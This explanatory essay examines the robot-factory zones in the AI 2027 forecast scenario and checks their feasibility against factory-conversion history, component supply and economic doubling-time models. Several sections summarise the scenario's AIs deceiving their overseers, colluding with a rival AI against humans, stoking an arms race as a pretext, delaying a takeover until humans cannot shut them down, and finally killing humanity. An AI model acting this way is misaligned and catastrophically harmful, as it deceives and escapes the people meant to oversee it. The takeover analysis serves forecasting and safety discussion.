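# Special economic zones in AI 2027: the scenario's robot economy

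## What the zones are and what they do in the story

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story. It follows artificial intelligence from the unreliable assistants of 2025 to systems that run most of the economy by 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a Berkeley nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, published it on 3 April 2025. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, who work on forecasting and AI policy, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote their material as a narrative. In the story's 2028, the United States and China open special economic zones, where the government suspends ordinary rules so that AI can direct the building of factories. These factories make robots, which build more factories. The zones appear in both of the story's endings, leading to human extinction in one and an age of plenty in the other.

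AI 2027's stated aim is predictive accuracy, and it recommends neither of its two endings. Its authors wrote the story one period at a time, discarded the first full draft and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. This process led them to the race ending. They added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. The endings diverge in October 2027, when OpenBrain, the leading American AI company in the story, has evidence that its best model, Agent-4, is secretly working against it. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using the model.

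The zones appear in the part of the story that Kokotajlo and colleagues trusted least. Up to the end of 2026, they were mostly extending existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. For 2027, when AI begins to speed up AI research, they thought events could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than written. From October 2027 on, they were guessing at the plans of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields, which they compared to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, criticized the forecast as a whole, telling the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it did not seem to rest on scientific evidence (April 2025 column, run in The Star as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*).

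### Real zones and fictional ones

Governments commonly use special economic zones, areas where they relax some of their rules, usually on taxes, customs, foreign ownership or labour, to attract investment. The best-known example is Shenzhen, next to Hong Kong. China opened it to foreign-owned factories in 1980, and it has since grown into a city of more than 17 million people.

The zones in *AI 2027* keep the suspended rules and change most of the rest. Shenzhen let markets into a planned economy. The fictional zones do nearly the reverse, since an AI acts as central planner inside them, even on American soil. Their purpose is also military: both governments create them to speed up an arms buildup. (The story has an earlier Chinese zone, the Centralized Development Zone that opens beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant in 2026, but that one holds a datacentre and its researchers, not a robot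 industry.)

### The race ending

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work in November 2027. Within weeks Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders, and by mid-2028 it is a superintelligence, far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. It still needs permission for large decisions, but the authorities almost always give it.

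The zones grow out of an arms race that the AIs encourage. Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using models from DeepCent, the leading Chinese AI company in the story, to build new drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and interceptors, and to prepare for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. It promises to deliver weapons that can resist all of this within a few months. The generals agree, despite their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. The Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Neither government knows that Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, have already agreed to support each other's interests against the humans and are using the threat as a pretext.

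Both countries respond by creating networks of zones for new factories and laboratories. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move in for very high salaries and company shares, and they do the physical work because there are not yet enough robots. Agent-5 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to direct them, including on the details of building a factory. They need this help because its designs are generations ahead of anything they have built before.

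Most of the zones' new capacity goes into making more capacity, and the rest makes consumer goods and weapons. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. AI 2027 puts the doubling time of this robot economy at about a year if it relied entirely on its own production. Early on, the zones grow considerably faster than that because they can buy what they lack from the human economy and cannibalise its equipment. This help matters less as the zones grow, because they learn to make their own supplies and come to need more than the human economy could sell them.

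In 2029 the two countries make peace. At the AIs' suggestion, they replace Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both nations flourish but actually inherits the goals of the two AIs it replaces. The zones were created because of the arms race, but they continue after it ends. By late 2029 they are overcrowded with robots and factories, so new ones open all over the world. People are easy to persuade by then because the early investors have become trillionaires. Most people live on a generous basic income or go through the motions of a job. Humans still do a little trade with the robot economy, such as hauling old machinery to collection sites for scrap.

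By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the old and new zones and large parts of the ocean, and the only space left is where people live. It grows too fast to avoid polluting. Consensus-1 gets permission to expand anyway, because trillions of dollars are at stake and it has captured governments and media. For about three months it builds around people, covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Then it decides the remaining humans are too much of an obstacle. In mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone by releasing biological weapons in major cities, and drones hunt down the survivors.

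### The slowdown ending

Here the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain goes back to a less powerful design whose reasoning people can read, and uses it to build a new line of models, Safer-1 to Safer-4.

The slowdown does not delay the zones. In February 2028 the President asks for advice, and Safer-3 lays out three options: hold the AIs back and fall behind China, race hard, or make a deal. The President chooses to race. DeepCent's model is making similar arguments in Beijing, and both countries announce zones in which a robot economy can grow without the usual red tape. The zones are running by May, at least as early as in the race ending, where the chapter that introduces them begins in mid-2028. They also work in much the same way. AIs phone every supplier, watch every factory worker through cameras, and explain how to install each piece of equipment. Robots can now do some human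 jobs, but they are in short supply, and the Pentagon gets first priority.

In July the two countries agree on a treaty, again built around a shared AI called Consensus-1, and the military buildup slows over the summer. There is another secret bargain, in which DeepCent-2 betrays China in return for a share of the resources in space. But in this ending OpenBrain's superintelligence, Safer-4, reports the whole conversation to the White House. The robot economy keeps growing through the autumn. In 2029 robots are everywhere, many diseases have cures, and basic income and foreign aid have ended poverty even in developing countries. Everyone shares in the goods, but wealth inequality soars and a very small circle of people controls the AIs.

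The zones open for the same military reason at about the same time in both branches, but one branch ends in extinction and the other in abundance. The difference is whether the AI doing the planning has the goals its makers intended. In AI 2027, the zones are dangerous because they multiply the power of whatever is in charge of them, not because of their legal form.

### Why the story needs them

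The most obvious benefit of the zones is speed. Outside them, the old rules still apply. In the race ending, new medicines pass through the US drug regulator at an unprecedented pace that the narrator calls "still excruciatingly slow". If factories, mines and power plants had to get permits at anything like that pace, a robot economy could hardly fill whole regions by 2030. Limiting the waivers to a few designated places also lets AI 2027 avoid the far larger political step of waiving the rules everywhere, though real governments might not accept even the zones.

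A subtler advantage of the zones is that they leave the ordinary economy outside them intact. People keep their homes, politicians and shops, and they get richer, so those who object have little harm to cite. *AI 2027* states that expansion into human areas would have met resistance had it come earlier. By the time it comes, the zones have made their investors enormously rich and political institutions no longer work as a check. The neighbouring economy also provides the zones with parts, materials and labour until they can supply themselves.

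The zones matter most for the takeover. At the end of 2027 Agent-5 already thinks it could plausibly launch a coup, but it holds off because people could still "pull the plug", and they have nuclear weapons and a lead in most physical capabilities. An AI in that position also needs people to supply its chips with electricity, spare parts and repairs, so killing or badly disrupting the workforce would be close to suicide. The zones gradually remove that dependence. Humans install the machines in 2028, but by late 2029 the AI no longer needs human workers. The zones aren't strictly necessary for a takeover, since AI 2027 suggests that a coup in 2027 might have worked. But they make success nearly certain, and an AI that cares more about reliability than speed would wait for that.

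Kokotajlo told Roose he was not sure what life would be like in 2030. If humans kept AI under control, he said, most people's lives might look much as they do now, except that nearby special economic zones full of very efficient robot factories would produce everything they needed. If things went badly, the sky might be full of pollution and the people might be dead, The Star reports. The hopeful version relies on the same separation between the zones and everyone else that lulls people in the race ending, where it lasts only until the AI runs out of room.

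### When the authors expect such an AI

The dates in the story depend on when AI of this kind exists. The year in the title was the authors' mode, the year they thought most likely, for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches human experts across the board). Their median, the date by which they thought the odds were even, was later because their forecast had a long tail of late dates. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Lifland's was 2030 for a superhuman coder, a milestone that comes before AGI.

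These forecasts have since moved in both directions. By August 2025 Kokotajlo's median had moved back to the end of 2029. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project moved his date for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In August 2026 the group graded its scenario in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and found the world moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. It saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged its AI projects, as it does in the story in mid-2026. In the story, that merger is an early move in the rivalry that later produces the zones.

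The latest forecast, from 10 November 2026, predicts much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher some time in 2027 and give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The biggest influence on their change of view was a report by the evaluation group METR. It estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts the AI-driven speedup about five months ahead of the scenario. Most of their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027, though one based on how much faster staff say AI makes them gave mid-2028.

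Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks they updated too quickly. METR measured the automation of AI research. People who expect broader superintelligence to take longer mostly doubt the next step, from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything, because it may require data from fields where data is slow to collect. The METR report provides no evidence either way about that step. In 2025, Roose was similarly unconvinced that superhuman coders would automatically pick up the other skills. The objection seems right about what the report can show, and it weakens the 35 to 65 per cent figure more than the forecast for AI research alone.

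The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down by much, and the slowdowns so far would hardly change it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If the forecast is right, AI that could plan the zones could exist in time for the story's 2028. But the milestone is about white-collar work, and in the story even a superintelligence starts out with human workers holding phones, so the forecast doesn't establish when the robots would arrive.

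## Converting existing factories to build robots

The first robots in the story are built in converted car factories. The United States builds about one million cars a month, and *AI 2027* estimates that buying and converting a tenth of the country's car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain starts converting factories in February 2028, and the story projects a million units a month by the middle of the year, about six months sooner than in the race ending.

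The 10% example accounts for only 100,000 of the million robots, and AI 2027 doesn't explain where the other 900,000 come from. Converting every car plant in the country would fill the gap but end domestic car production. New plants could help, though in the West they usually take two years or more to build. The example assumes one robot per car, but most robots are much smaller than cars, so the most promising answer is that a converted plant could build more than one robot for each car it used to make.

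Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the post Scott Alexander refers readers to for robot numbers, estimates by weight how many robots car factories could make. A car weighs about 1,500 kg and a humanoid robot about 80 kg, so if half the capacity is lost in conversion, the capacity used to make one car could make about nine robots. At that ratio, the factories that make the world's 90 million cars a year could make nearly a billion robots a year instead, and Todd thinks the conversion might take under five years. Converting a tenth of American car factories would yield about 940,000 robots a month, almost exactly the missing amount.

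Weight may be the wrong measure, though. In the LessWrong discussion of Todd's post, *Once robots can do physical jobs*, several readers objected that a humanoid has far more motors and joints than a car, so each kilogram takes more machining. Todd accepted a factor of two for this. Using floor space instead gives a lower estimate. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) took the output target of one American humanoid factory, cut it by 40%, and got about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. Car plants make about 0.1 cars per square foot a year, so the ratio falls back to about one robot per car.

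Tesla is replacing a car line in Fremont, California, with one for its humanoid robot, Optimus. Tesla listed the old line's capacity as 100,000 cars a year, and Auto24's *Tesla розібрала свій автозавод у Фремонті* (2026) gives the new line's planned capacity as a million robots a year, or ten robots for each car. If Tesla achieves that ratio, a tenth of American car capacity really could make a million robots a month. Tesla is nowhere near the planned capacity yet.

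The scenario also uses the word "robots" broadly. Its million robots include driverless vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment, and many can't move at all and are closer to new kinds of machine tool. A car plant would need little conversion to make driverless cars. How large an increase in production a million robots represents depends heavily on the mix of machines, as a comparison with Denain and Rivière's estimates of world production shows.

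| Type of robot | World production, 2025 | Growth needed to make 12 million a year of this type alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 750-fold |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 148-fold |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 21-fold |
| Drones | 16 million | none |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | none |

Production of humanoid robots has been doubling every six months. If that continues, about 64,000 will be made in 2026. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. But the scenario only requires a million assorted machines a month, which is very different from making a million humanoids.

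### The wartime precedent

The case for converting factories quickly starts with the Second World War, when car makers switched to making planes and tanks. *AI 2027* has the conversion go about five times faster because superintelligences manage it, but calls that figure a reasonable guess and very uncertain. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander cites Willow Run, the bomber plant that Ford built in Michigan, which he says went from the government's request to a bomber an hour in three years. The argument is that if 1940s bureaucrats could do that in three years, a superintelligence could do it in one. Alexander admits he is sceptical of even this threefold speed-up.

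The history of Ford's Willow Run bomber plant supports the three-year figure. Construction began on 18 April 1941, according to Airplanes Online's *B-24 Liberator Willow Run Assembly Plant*. The first Ford-built bomber came off the line within 14 months of groundbreaking, and The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti’s oldest claim to fame* reports that reaching the promised rate of one bomber an hour took another two years. *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a museum history from The Henry Ford, records that workers finished 453 aircraft in 468 hours in April 1944. Ford was not unusually slow, since William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, expected the industry to need 18 months to get its machine tools in place and 18 more to reach peak output, according to USO's *Detroit Defied Reality to Help Win World War II*.

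At five times Ford's speed, Willow Run would have produced its first bomber in under three months and reached full output in a little over seven. On that schedule, a conversion begun in February 2028 would reach full output in September. That is soon enough for the race ending, whose deadline is the end of the year, but not for the slowdown ending, where producing a million robots a month by mid-year would require going seven to nine times faster than Ford did. At Alexander's threefold rate, full output would arrive in early 2029, too late for either ending.

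Willow Run is an odd model for a conversion, since Ford built it from scratch on farmland. Starting with an existing plant saves construction time, but most of the three years went on getting the line to work. The Detroit Historical Society's *Encyclopedia Of Detroit* describes Ford's struggle to apply car-assembly methods to aircraft and to attract workers to a remote site with little housing. The Army also revised the design eight times between September 1940 and December 1941, and each revision meant expensive alterations to the line. By 1943 critics were calling the plant "Will it Run".

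A superintelligence could avoid some of this by hiring a car plant's existing workforce, telling each worker what to do, and refusing to change a design once production had started. But in the scenario, the AIs make decades of design progress by May 2028, so they would have to choose between building large numbers of outdated robots and repeatedly rebuilding their production lines.

### Why five times faster

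Paying for the factories is the easy part, because OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by early 2028 and can buy all the factories it needs with a fraction of a per cent of its shares. The owners are also eager to become partners. This is plausible given that, as Alexander points out, OpenAI was already worth more in 2025 than all American car makers except Tesla combined.

The speed is supposed to come from the AIs' close management of workers and suppliers. In the LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo argued that SpaceX seems to move about five times faster than Blue Origin, so better management must be able to speed up work at least that much despite physical bottlenecks. He added that a superintelligence should outdo Elon Musk by at least as much as Musk outdoes his competitors. He guessed that it could plan a refit in a week and carry it out in six months, reaching a million humanoids a year,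 and then a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence arriving. If production grew smoothly between those points, it would pass a million humanoids per month after roughly eight months, which is again closer to the race ending's schedule. Todd agreed that a factor of five sounded plausible, and the original post gives a range of two to ten.

*AI 2027* makes a similar comparison, citing a remark by Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, that Musk built one of the world's largest datacentres in about a tenth of the normal time. In the story, nearly a million superintelligences run the conversion, each as far above Musk as he is above an ordinary construction manager. Kokotajlo and colleagues take Huang's claim "with a massive grain of salt" and would have projected much faster growth if they had taken it at face value.

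They probably should have discounted it further, because Musk has also tried to mass-produce robots, with much less success. Existing suppliers already make most of the parts for a datacentre. For Optimus, Musk told investors, "there is no supply chain", so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself, according to AllMind AI's transcript of the call. In January 2025 Musk promised 10,000 Optimus robots that year. A year later he admitted that none were doing useful work, the news site Electrek reports. Musk's advantage over ordinary managers evidently shrinks a lot when the parts don't exist yet. Kokotajlo would answer that Musk is one man thinking at human speed. That is fair, but it also makes the datacentre weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do.

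### The conversion at Fremont

Tesla's new Optimus line is the closest real test of the story's plan. The company stopped building Model S and Model X cars at the site in early May 2026 and cleared out the old assembly lines in 46 days. On 21 October it announced that Optimus production had started, calling this stage "Early Ramp" and giving no output target, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026). The changeover took less than six months without superintelligence, at the fast end of the six to ten months that Denain and Rivière give for refitting an American car plant.

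Cutting six to ten months by a factor of five leaves five to nine weeks. Tesla spent more than six weeks just removing the old equipment.

High-volume production is much further off. Tesla was building several hundred robots a week in August, about ten times its spring output, according to a report by The Information cited in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). The old line could build about 1,900 cars a week. Managers want more than 1,000 robots a week by the end of the year and eventually 20,000, but they are contending with fragile hands, misaligned parts and suppliers whose quality slips at volume. Musk has warned that the early ramp will be "quite flat and long". Tesla's Cybertruck took over a year to get from first production to meaningful volume, even though Tesla could draw on its experience making cars.

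This repeats the pattern of Willow Run, where a quick start was followed by a long period of fixing problems that appeared only when the line ran. In *AI 2027*, the AIs still need real-world experimentation, but much less than human engineers would, because they have excellent simulations and data from the large robot fleets that companies have built by 2027. Companies are starting to build such fleets, and Tesla uses most of its Optimus robots for testing, training and data collection. Simulation helps less with wear. To find out whether a robot hand survives months of factory work, someone has to put one through an equivalent amount of work, and an AI that thinks faster can shorten that only by designing better accelerated tests.

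### Gearboxes, sensors and magnets

A converted factory also needs parts. Many are plentiful, and the world makes tens of billions of bearings and seven billion cameras a year. Denain and Rivière found that precision reducers were in the shortest supply. These are the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint, and a humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. If every suitable reducer now made went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year, a twenty-fourth of the scenario's rate. On the same basis, there would be enough torque sensors and high-resolution encoders for 1.25 million robots a year, planetary roller screws for 1.5 million and servo motors for about 4.5 million. Tesla's current design has around 50 actuators in each hand, and if the industry followed it, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

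Reducers need micrometre tolerances but not clean rooms, and Chinese manufacturers are already expanding aggressively. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise reducer output 10 to 30 times by 2030. Robots for warehouses and light manufacturing can often make do with simple grippers. Magnet supply is harder to judge. One participant in the LessWrong discussion worried about neodymium, a rare earth whose supply datacentres were already straining, but nobody there quantified the problem. Todd mentioned an estimate that making a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's current lithium production, but this would only become a problem much later than 2028.

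Denain and Rivière's overall forecast is a useful check because it assumes that demand surges at the end of 2027, almost exactly when the scenario requires it. With humans in charge, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The scenario's 12 million machines a year is a little above that range and arrives at least two years earlier. If their three years were sped up fivefold, production would reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year in about August 2028, before counting any other kind of machine. Whether the scenario's timeline is plausible therefore depends almost entirely on the fivefold speedup, and on whether it applies to gearbox suppliers as well as car plants. An AI can find every spare reducer in the world by phone, but to get 24 times as many it has to expand the suppliers' factories too, and those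 need machine tools of their own.

### Bodies, brains and skilled hands

Producing a million robots a month would matter much less if the robots couldn't do much. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about what holds today's humanoids back. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the main problem is their AI, as it was with self-driving cars. If so, better AI would make the existing bodies useful almost at once. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, thinks the hardware is also inadequate. Human hands are full of touch sensors, and picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Lee worries as much about reliability as dexterity, since a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week isn't worth buying. He expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a good prototype and hundreds of millions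 of affordable, repairable robots.

So far, both AI and hardware have limited Tesla's Optimus robots, which can't handle general tasks and have hands that break. In October Tesla moved its target for customer deliveries to late 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) lists hands, durability and AI as the reasons. A superintelligence would fix the AI immediately. Fixing the hands and durability would take new hardware, which it could design quickly but would still have to build and test.

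Lee also worries about tacit knowledge, which skilled workers have but nobody has written down. He thinks restarting the chip plants might take decades if everyone in the industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. A conversion lasting a few months doesn't leave time for that kind of learning.

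In *AI 2027*, however, the working factories that OpenBrain takes over in 2028 keep their staff, so the AIs can ask an experienced machinist why a press keeps jamming. Lee himself thinks AI could direct people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them affordably. His doubts therefore apply mostly to the later stages of the scenario, when the zones have to run without human workers.

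## How fast the robot economy could double

*AI 2027* puts the zones' doubling time at about a year if they were truly autonomous, and at less than that while they can trade with the human economy. How far the zones can spread by 2030 depends on this doubling time.

A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year. The world economy now doubles roughly every 20 years, which means growth of 3.5% a year. Doubling every two years would mean growth of 41% a year, and doubling every year would mean 100%. Over five years, an economy would grow almost sixfold if it doubled every two years, 32-fold if it doubled every year, and about a thousandfold if it doubled every six months.

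According to an appendix to the story, economic growth accelerates by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 31.6, over a few years. This would shorten a 20-year doubling time to about 0.63 years, so the economy would triple every year. A one-year doubling time would be an acceleration of 1.3 orders of magnitude, so the two figures are roughly consistent if the larger one includes the boost from trade.

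### A factory's weight in cars

The one-year figure rests partly on what Kokotajlo and colleagues call "quick napkin math" about Tesla's factory in Shanghai. They estimated the factory's weight from the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. The factory has 4.5 million square feet, so at the same weight per square foot it would weigh about 590,000 tons. This is probably too high, because a skyscraper needs stronger supports. The factory makes 750,000 cars a year, which weigh about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons in total. It therefore produces its own weight in cars in about five months. They suggest that a fully robotic economy run by superintelligences could perhaps reproduce itself in less than a year if it had enough raw materials.

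But to copy itself, the car factory would have to make presses, welding robots, paint shops and a very large building instead of cars. It also uses steel, glass, batteries and chips made by other companies, and a self-sufficient economy has to double the mines, steel mills, chip plants and power stations needed to produce them. If those facilities weighed five times as much as the car factory, the same calculation would give a doubling time of 2.4 years. Weight is also a crude measure, since a ton of concrete floor is much easier to make than a ton of machine tools. The calculation shows that the last step of manufacturing is fast, but most of the uncertainty is in the earlier steps.

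The AI 2027 appendix also argues that the robot economy could double in far less than a year. Plants and insects often double in weeks, and bacteria in hours. The appendix suggests that the robot economy might eventually include new algae that doubled twice a day and covered the ocean in two months. Doubling at that rate would be about four orders of magnitude faster than today's economy. Other engineered species would eat the otherwise indigestible algae and turn it into useful products for floating factories.

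These comparisons show that physics allows complicated things to copy themselves quickly, but not how long it would take to design them or whether they could make anything else. A fly makes only more flies, from food that other organisms have produced, whereas a robot economy has to make chips and turbines. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that predicting this is like asking the inventors of the steam engine how quickly a modern car factory would produce its own weight in cars.

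### Forethought's three stages

Economists who study full automation broadly agree that self-copying machines would completely change economic growth. In their review of this literature, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate, while automating research alone might not. They don't give a doubling time.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note by Tom Davidson and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, divides the explosion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, much as it does in the zones of 2028. In the second, robots replace the workers and can build more robots without human help. The third is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things much faster than large ones can.

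The first stage might raise physical output about tenfold. Davidson and Hadshar get this by multiplying three gains: workers become twice as productive, firms become three times as productive through better organisation, and the number of manual workers doubles as people leave desk jobs. The first two figures come mainly from the gap between average workers and firms and the best ones. This seems optimistic, because the best firms often have better equipment as well as better managers, and twice as many workers would need more equipment. The gain also happens only once, so it could speed up the zones' early growth but couldn't sustain a yearly doubling.

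For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways:

- **From the value of factories.** American manufacturing adds value each year equal to a little under half the value of its buildings and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster. Robots would also replace expensive human labour and work through the night, though new factories take time to build. The result is roughly a year or less.
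- **From the cost of a robot.** A $100,000 humanoid that did $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. But a robot population that doubled this fast would need new factories within weeks, which would be extremely expensive. Allowing for this gives one to two years, and cheap AI engineering might bring it back to a year or less.

Davidson and Hadshar trust the second method less. The world's robot population last took six years to double, so doubling in even a year would be much faster than the recent pace. They expect growth to speed up after that, because manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Judging by other industries, the growth rate might double after the robot population has doubled one to five times. To suggest how fast growth could eventually become, they point to fruit flies, whose populations can double in days, and rats, whose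 populations take about six weeks.

### What every industry buys from every other

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, makes a much more detailed estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder assumes that AI can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, but assumes neither superintelligence nor new technology. Every industry keeps using its 2017 production methods, except that robots and computers replace the workers.

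His method uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the US government's table for 402 industries. It shows, for example, how much electricity, ore and machining goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium.
2. Add the buildings and equipment that each industry needs, and how quickly they wear out.
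3. Replace the workers with robots and computer chips, and add these to the list of things the economy has to make.
4. Assume that everything left over goes into new capacity, and find the mix of industries that can grow fastest together.

In symbols, the last step solves x = Ax + Dx + gKx, where x is the output of every industry and g is the growth rate. Per dollar of yearly output, A is what the industries use up in production, D is what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and K is the equipment they need. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest possible g.

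Suppose an economy has only one industry, in which a dollar's worth of machines produces a dollar of output a year. Each dollar of output uses up 45 cents of materials and 5 cents of repairs. The remaining 50 cents buys new machines, so the growth rate g is 0.5 a year. The new machines also produce output, so growth compounds, and the economy doubles in 0.69/0.5, or about 1.4 years.

For the real economy, Binder gets a doubling time of about a year. His technical write-up, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), gives growth rates under increasingly demanding assumptions. Converted into doubling times in months, they are:

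| Each row adds an assumption to the ones above | Current working hours | Staffed around the clock | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| The economy has to build robots and chips to replace workers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Equipment takes one month to come into use and buildings six | 18 | 14 | 9 |
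| People consume a large share of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Binder expects a robot economy to operate somewhere between the last two columns. With construction lags but no consumption, it would double every 9 to 14 months, which closely matches *AI 2027*'s figure. The zones in the story also make consumer goods and weapons, which slows their growth. Binder estimates that they would double every 20 months if they reinvested only half their output.

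The table also casts doubt on Forethought's tenfold gain. Even if every American plant ran nonstop, the growth rate would only slightly more than double. Most of a tenfold increase would therefore have to come from getting more out of each machine-hour or from building more machines.

Binder's method has a good record in ordinary conditions. In 1945 Leontief used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. But the fastest-growing economy is unlike any that has existed. Machinery rises from 1.1% of output to 17%, and basic metals from 0.6% to almost 7%, while making robots takes up only 1.4%. If this is right, the zones would be full of foundries, building sites and machine-tool plants, and making the robots that get so much attention in the story would be a small part of the work.

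The central estimate assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. Binder writes in his article that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth, but in his own technical figures it lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18 when factories are staffed around the clock. A robot that keeps breaking down is in effect an expensive robot, so the reliability problems that worry Timothy B. Lee could slow the explosion considerably without preventing it.

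Energy could also slow the doubling. Building enough to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's oil, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Switching entirely to nuclear power, or to solar panels with four hours of batteries, would lengthen the doubling time to 17 or 18 months, not counting construction lags. The solar estimate is probably too short, because four hours of storage wouldn't keep a factory running all night. Mineral shortages have much less effect, because mining is only about 1% of output.

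The methods of 2017, however, suit human workers, and better methods would speed up growth. Superintelligence should help develop them, and Binder himself doesn't expect technology to stay the same for more than a few doublings.

The agreement between these estimates is some evidence for them, but less than it seems, because they aren't fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their factory-value method, and *AI 2027* refers readers to an earlier Forethought report that it basically agrees with. All of them also assume that robots can do essentially every physical job. They estimate how fast the economy could grow once that is true, but not when it will become true.

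### Starting from today's economy

Binder's one-year doubling applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition, using 71 broader industries and keeping people's consumption at its current level. Machinery and metals double within months, but electricity takes about four years to double and about two more to double again. Even with factories staffed around the clock and no construction lags, the first doubling of electricity takes 2.4 years.

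Electricity output is slow to double because the industry is already large and new power plants are expensive. Binder treats electricity as the best single measure of the economy's size, since everything else needs it. Chip production could be even slower to double. The model groups advanced chip plants with the rest of the electronics industry, which could hide a bottleneck.

A four-year wait seems hard to square with *AI 2027*'s claim that trade makes the zones grow faster. The claim makes more sense for a small robot economy inside a large human one, which Binder describes with a simple equation:

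dK/dt = gK + I

Suppose the robot economy would double every year on its own and also receives $1 trillion of equipment a year from outside. If it starts with $1 trillion of capital, it doubles in six months. Once it has $20 trillion, the same amount of equipment shortens the next doubling by only about two weeks.

So the trade effect can be huge in 2028, as *AI 2027* has it, and then fade. It can't make the economy as a whole double quickly, because there is no larger economy for it to draw on. Cannibalising old equipment saves a few months at most in Binder's model, since most existing equipment is already used to make things that people need, and much of the rest of the capital is housing. In the story people are getting richer throughout, so there would be even less to spare.

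### Filling the ocean by 2030

*AI 2027* doesn't check its doubling time against its own dates, so this is a rough calculation. At the end of 2028, the zones are making a million robots a month, or 12 million a year. If production doubles over the following year, they build about 17 million robots in 2029 and a total of 24 million by the end of March 2030, not counting the few million built in 2028. A doubling time of 0.63 years would add only 8 million to that total.

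By then the robot economy is supposed to have spread over large parts of the ocean. If "large parts" means a tenth of the ocean, that is about 36 million square kilometres, and the 24 million robots would average one per 1.5 square kilometres. Even a sparse one robot per hectare would take 3.6 billion robots. To build that many in 15 months, the zones would have to double their production every six weeks, which is the doubling time Forethought gives for rats.

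Counting robots may understate the growth, because a solar farm or a mining raft can cover a lot of water with few robots. But the zones would still have to make all the panels and rafts. Learning by doing doesn't close the gap either. Even if the first doubling took a year and the growth rate doubled with each doubling of capacity, the fastest case in Forethought's range, capacity would grow less than threefold by the end of March 2030.

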